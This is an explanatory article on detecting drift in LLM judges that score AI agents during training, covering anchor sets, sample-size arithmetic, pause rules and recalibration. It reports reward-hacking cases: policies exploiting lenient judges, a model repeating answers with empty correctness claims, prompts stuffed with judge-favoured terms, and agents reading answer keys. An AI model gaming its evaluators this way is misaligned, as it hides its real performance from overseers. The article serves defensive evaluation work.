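Developers can detect judge-side drift by having the current judge regularly re-score an anchor set, a fixed collection of labelled runs that never enters training. The runs and labels stay the same, so any change in the scores beyond the usual variation must come from the judge.

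*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a preprint, tested this on chat answers and summaries that people had already rated. After every fifth new item, the judge re-scored one of 200 anchors. Partway through, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. On chat answers, detection typically took about 500 new items, or 100 re-scored anchors. The method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs when it used 50 anchors and re-scored one after every twentieth item. All these runs reused the scores of the same two models, so they don't show how often the method would detect other changes.

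The anchor set can't detect policy-driven drift because it contains none of the agent's new behaviour. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, a frozen judge accepted more and more of the policy's wrong answers during training, but it would have scored an anchor set the same throughout, apart from random variation.

Li's test also tracks only the judge's average score relative to the human labels, so it would miss a new judge that is stricter on some runs and more lenient on others by the same amount. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as essay graders, and agreement with human graders clearly rose in two cases and fell in two. A developer should check both the average score and the agreement on individual anchors. A change that affects only one kind of task may still be hard to detect in a set that mixes several kinds.

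The labels can go out of date too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, which covers about 1.26 million human comparisons between fixed model versions, argues that people's standards have risen. If standards rise during a long project, a judge could keep agreeing with the old labels after people have stopped agreeing with them, so people need to relabel some anchors from time to time.

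### How many labels it takes

Suppose a judge agreed with people on 90% of runs at the start of training, and the developer wants to notice if this falls to 80%. A common choice is a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size, which is called 80% power. With independently labelled runs, the number needed at each of the two times is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

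= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196,

or about 200. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two agreement rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. Noticing a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 680 runs at each time, while a fall to 70% would take only about 60.

An anchor set can need fewer because the judge reads the same runs both times. Let b be the share of anchors that the judge used to get right and now gets wrong, and c the share that changed the other way. Then

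n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

If b is 12% and c is 2%, agreement again falls by 10 points, but 102 anchors are enough. If the judge's old and new mistakes are unrelated, b is 18%, c is 8%, and n is 196 again. The saving in sample size then disappears, but people would still have to label only one set instead of two.

Tracking a particular kind of error takes more labels. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 20% to 40% takes about 78 failed runs at each of the two points being compared. If a quarter of the agent's runs fail, people would have to label about 310 runs at each point to find that many.

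Repeated testing also causes false alarms. If a developer ran ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. Lowering the level to 0.5% for each test brings that chance down to about 5%, but raises the number of runs needed in the main example from about 200 to about 330. Li simulated a monitor that repeated an ordinary test after every re-scored anchor. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chat answers in which nothing had changed.

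Li's own method lets a developer check for drift at any time. It works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each re-scored anchor multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the judge is unchanged. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 and triggers a false alarm is at most 1%, however often the developer checks. If the judge has changed, the stake tends to grow. On chat answers, Li ran ten such series, covering rises and falls in five kinds of score, which limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10%. Two of 60 unchanged streams produced a false alarm.

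### Labelling the agent's latest runs

To detect policy-driven drift, people or a reliable program have to label runs by the current policy. A program can do this often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used one every 10 training steps, and each time the policy answered the same 100 problems twice. For each suspected trick, the researchers measured the share of the 200 answers that used it, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge. They then subtracted the share at step 0 so that the judge's initial mistakes didn't count as something the policy had learned.

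The researchers also used a judge built to accept any answer outside the required box. The policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 such answers had been accepted. In a run they had not seeded with the trick, the policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 and never learned to exploit it. A flat curve can therefore mean that the policy hasn't found the weakness yet.

Checks that rely on human labels have to be less frequent. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitored judges of short texts that explain why it recommends a title. Each week, at least three people labelled each of about 300 new texts. The sample included texts that the judge had passed on the first attempt, passed after a revision, or rejected, and it oversampled new titles, where the judge was most likely to err.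 A developer who oversamples some groups has to weight them by their real frequency when estimating overall error rates.

The team tracked how often the judge passed good texts, how often it rejected bad ones, and whether it rejected them for the right reason. For an agent that trains on pairwise verdicts, the developer should also report agreement separately according to how close the two runs were. A single average would hide results like those in Yu's spacecraft experiment, where the judge did little better than chance when two crashes were nearly equal.

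During Netflix's five-week test, the agreement scores never triggered an alert. People who read the samples still found recurring problems, such as comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that had the same tags but very different cultural contexts. Some texts met every criterion but were confusing. An agreement rate can't reveal a problem that the labelling instructions leave out, so someone has to read the runs in addition to counting errors. Small samples also miss rare exploits, since a trick used in 1% of runs would appear only about twice in a sample of 200.

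### Deciding in advance when to pause

The developer should set the limits before training, because a rising reward curve makes a warning easy to dismiss. A fixed limit, such as a 10-point fall in agreement, is simple, but a batch of runs that people would also find hard to judge could trigger it.

Netflix's limit depends on the human raters. Kong and colleagues compare the judge and each rater with the majority label, and raise an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. Suppose three raters score 95%, 92% and 89%. Their average is 92% and their standard deviation is 3 points, so the limit is 86%. In a harder week, they might score 95%, 85% and 75%. The average would then be 85% and the standard deviation 10 points, so the limit would fall to 65%, and the judge could get much worse without an alert. A developer could prevent this by also setting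 a minimum score that doesn't depend on the raters.

The next table suggests what to do first after pausing an agent's training.

| Warning | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the anchors change more than usual | Judge-side drift | Restore the recorded judge and regrade the affected runs |
| Anchors are steady, but the judge accepts more failures in new runs | Policy-driven drift | Return to an earlier checkpoint and find out what the judge is accepting |
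| Both happen | Both kinds of drift | Compare the old and new judges on old and new runs |
| The judge's scores rise, but success on program-checked tasks doesn't | Either kind of drift | Check the anchors first |

The order matters because a change in the judge can look like a change in the agent. When Li told a judge to grade more strictly, the monitored product appeared to get worse. Li waited up to 300 items for the anchors to react before blaming the product, and correctly diagnosed judge drift in 110 of 120 runs on chat answers. In half of those runs, the product had also become worse. Li's rule reports only the judge's change in such cases, because the product's scores can't be trusted until someone fixes the judge.

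### Giving the judge some correct answers

A developer may be able to prevent some exploits with a few known answers. In the preprint *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The model judged its own answers using its latest weights. The reward was the log probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct.

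At first this worked almost as well as checking the answers with a program. Across six trials, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When the researchers trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model began to state its answer before working it out, repeat it many times, and add empty claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". As in Zhou's experiments, a panel didn't solve the problem. Adding three frozen models from other developers as judges made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

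Rentschler and Roberts then included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a random share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge was given answers to 10% of the problems, and fell only slightly when it was given answers to 1%. They don't say how many times they ran this experiment, and they tested only one model on one set of problems.

They suggest that the known answers keep the judge's idea of correctness grounded. The form of the reward may also help explain why so few known answers were enough. If the judge's probability of "yes" rises from 90% to 99%, the reward rises by only about 0.1. But if the judge knows the answer and gives a wrong attempt a probability of 0.1%, that attempt scores almost 7 points below a correct one. The method subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so these large differences strongly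 affect the update. With pass-or-fail rewards and standard GRPO, 1% known answers might not be enough.

This measure mainly addresses policy-driven drift, although in this case the judge was changing too. An agent developer could similarly mix tasks that have checking programs with tasks that don't. But the agent must not be able to tell them apart, or it could learn to do the work properly only on the checked ones. Known answers also can't correct exploits that work only on tasks without them. If the judge can solve the task itself, the developer could also make it commit to an answer before comparing it with the agent's.

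### Checks that the judge can't override

Wahi describes an exploit that needed no change to the agent's weights. A language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt of an agent that reviewed documents for violations of company policy, aiming to raise the agent's scores. One judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The new prompt made the agent start every explanation with standard text full of terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding violations.

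Wahi doesn't give the number of cases, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20. No set of fewer than 65 cases could produce both percentages, so the before and after figures may cover different cases. The paper has one author, and its results come from single runs.

To limit such failures, Wahi added deterministic checks. A program applies fixed rules, and a language model can't overrule its rejections. The program limits the number of edits, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the output format is unchanged. It also reverses an edit if the pass rate falls afterwards. In about fifty rounds of editing, these checks and an impossible test case stopped 13 changes. Six were edits that a language-model reviewer had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

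An impossible test case is one where the only passing answer is one no honest agent would give, such as flagging an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. An agent that passes has probably seen the answer key. A case like this exposed agents that had found stored answers and scored 47 out of 47. The same agent setup scored 68.1% without access to the answer files.

Deterministic checks can also catch a broken judge. In an early version of the system, an edit replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's replies and recorded a default score of 3 for each. The average error then fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores. A developer who re-scores an anchor set should therefore count unreadable replies separately.

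The format and editing checks might not stop an agent from copying the judge's vocabulary, because that edit is valid and raises the pass rate. Wahi expects held-out cases to reveal obvious examples, but if the same judge grades those cases, the favoured terms should raise their scores too. The problem was visible here because comparison with human decisions showed that the agent had not become better at finding violations. To detect policy-driven drift, the developer needs at least one measure of success that doesn't depend on the judge.

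### Recalibrating the judge

Once fresh labels show that a judge has become less accurate, the developer can rewrite its prompt. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic ways to do this on chatbot conversations from online shops. The judge scored 500 conversation turns in sequence from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared its scores with average human ratings. After item 214, they abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-rated conversations. The judge's model stayed the same, so this resembles policy-driven drift, except that the conversations did not change in response to the judge's mistakes.

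The software rewrote the prompt six times on a fixed schedule. The table covers one method, which adds rules and examples based on earlier errors and then rewrites the rubric. It shows the median reduction in average error across three runs, compared with never changing the original prompt. "Low–First" and "Split" are two of the ways the researchers changed the mix.

| Judge and change | Before the change | Just after | After the next rewrite | End |
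|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, Low–First | 57.9% | 6.8% | 5.4% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 4, Low–First | 51.2% | 23.0% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Split | 59.5% | −36.5% | −42.5% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4, Split | 47.3% | 26.7% | 29.2% | 43.8% |

Negative values mean the rewritten prompt was worse than the original. The GPT judge lost more of its advantage after the change than the Gemma judge did, and the first rewrite after the change didn't help it. When another method rewrote only the rubric at that point, the GPT judge's error in the Split condition was more than twice its error with the original prompt.

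This may have happened because the software tested new prompts on labelled items from before the previous rewrite, so it tested the first rewrite after the change only on old conversations. Developers should test a new prompt on recent runs as well as old ones.

By the end, all the methods again did better than the original prompt, but most by a smaller margin than before the change. For the best method with Gemma on Low–First, the average error rose from 0.35 to 0.58 points after the change and ended at 0.47, so recalibration recovered about half the loss. Some of the advantage over the original prompt may also come from a mismatch in what was scored, since the original prompt shown in the paper asks only about bias, while the human scores also cover toxicity and personalisation.

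Kleinkop and colleagues also tried rewriting the prompt whenever recent errors grew large. With GPT-5.4-nano, the most sensitive version reduced one method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 but needed more rewrites. In all these tests, the software received a human score immediately after every item, which is unrealistic for an agent that produces thousands of runs.

Replacing the missing human labels with the judge's own verdicts would be as harmful here as in retraining the judge. In the parking example, the judge passes 95 of 100 late runs, but only 50 end at the nearest lot. A rubric that accepts any lot matches the judge's verdicts on all 100 runs, while one that requires the nearest lot matches them on only 55, so the software would keep the lenient rubric. If people checked the map and labeled the runs, the strict rubric would match their labels on all 100 runs and the lenient one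 on 55.

Wrong labels from other sources can do similar damage. In one of Wahi's tests, a contract without the required tax clauses was labelled acceptable because of a software error. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt to make its output match the label.

Labels from another language model carry a similar risk if it shares the judge's mistakes. People should therefore label the runs used for recalibration, without seeing the judge's verdict. They should also have access to evidence such as the saved file or the map, because the agent's own account may have misled the judge. The developer should hold some of these labels back from recalibration to test the new judge, then re-score the anchors to set a new baseline.
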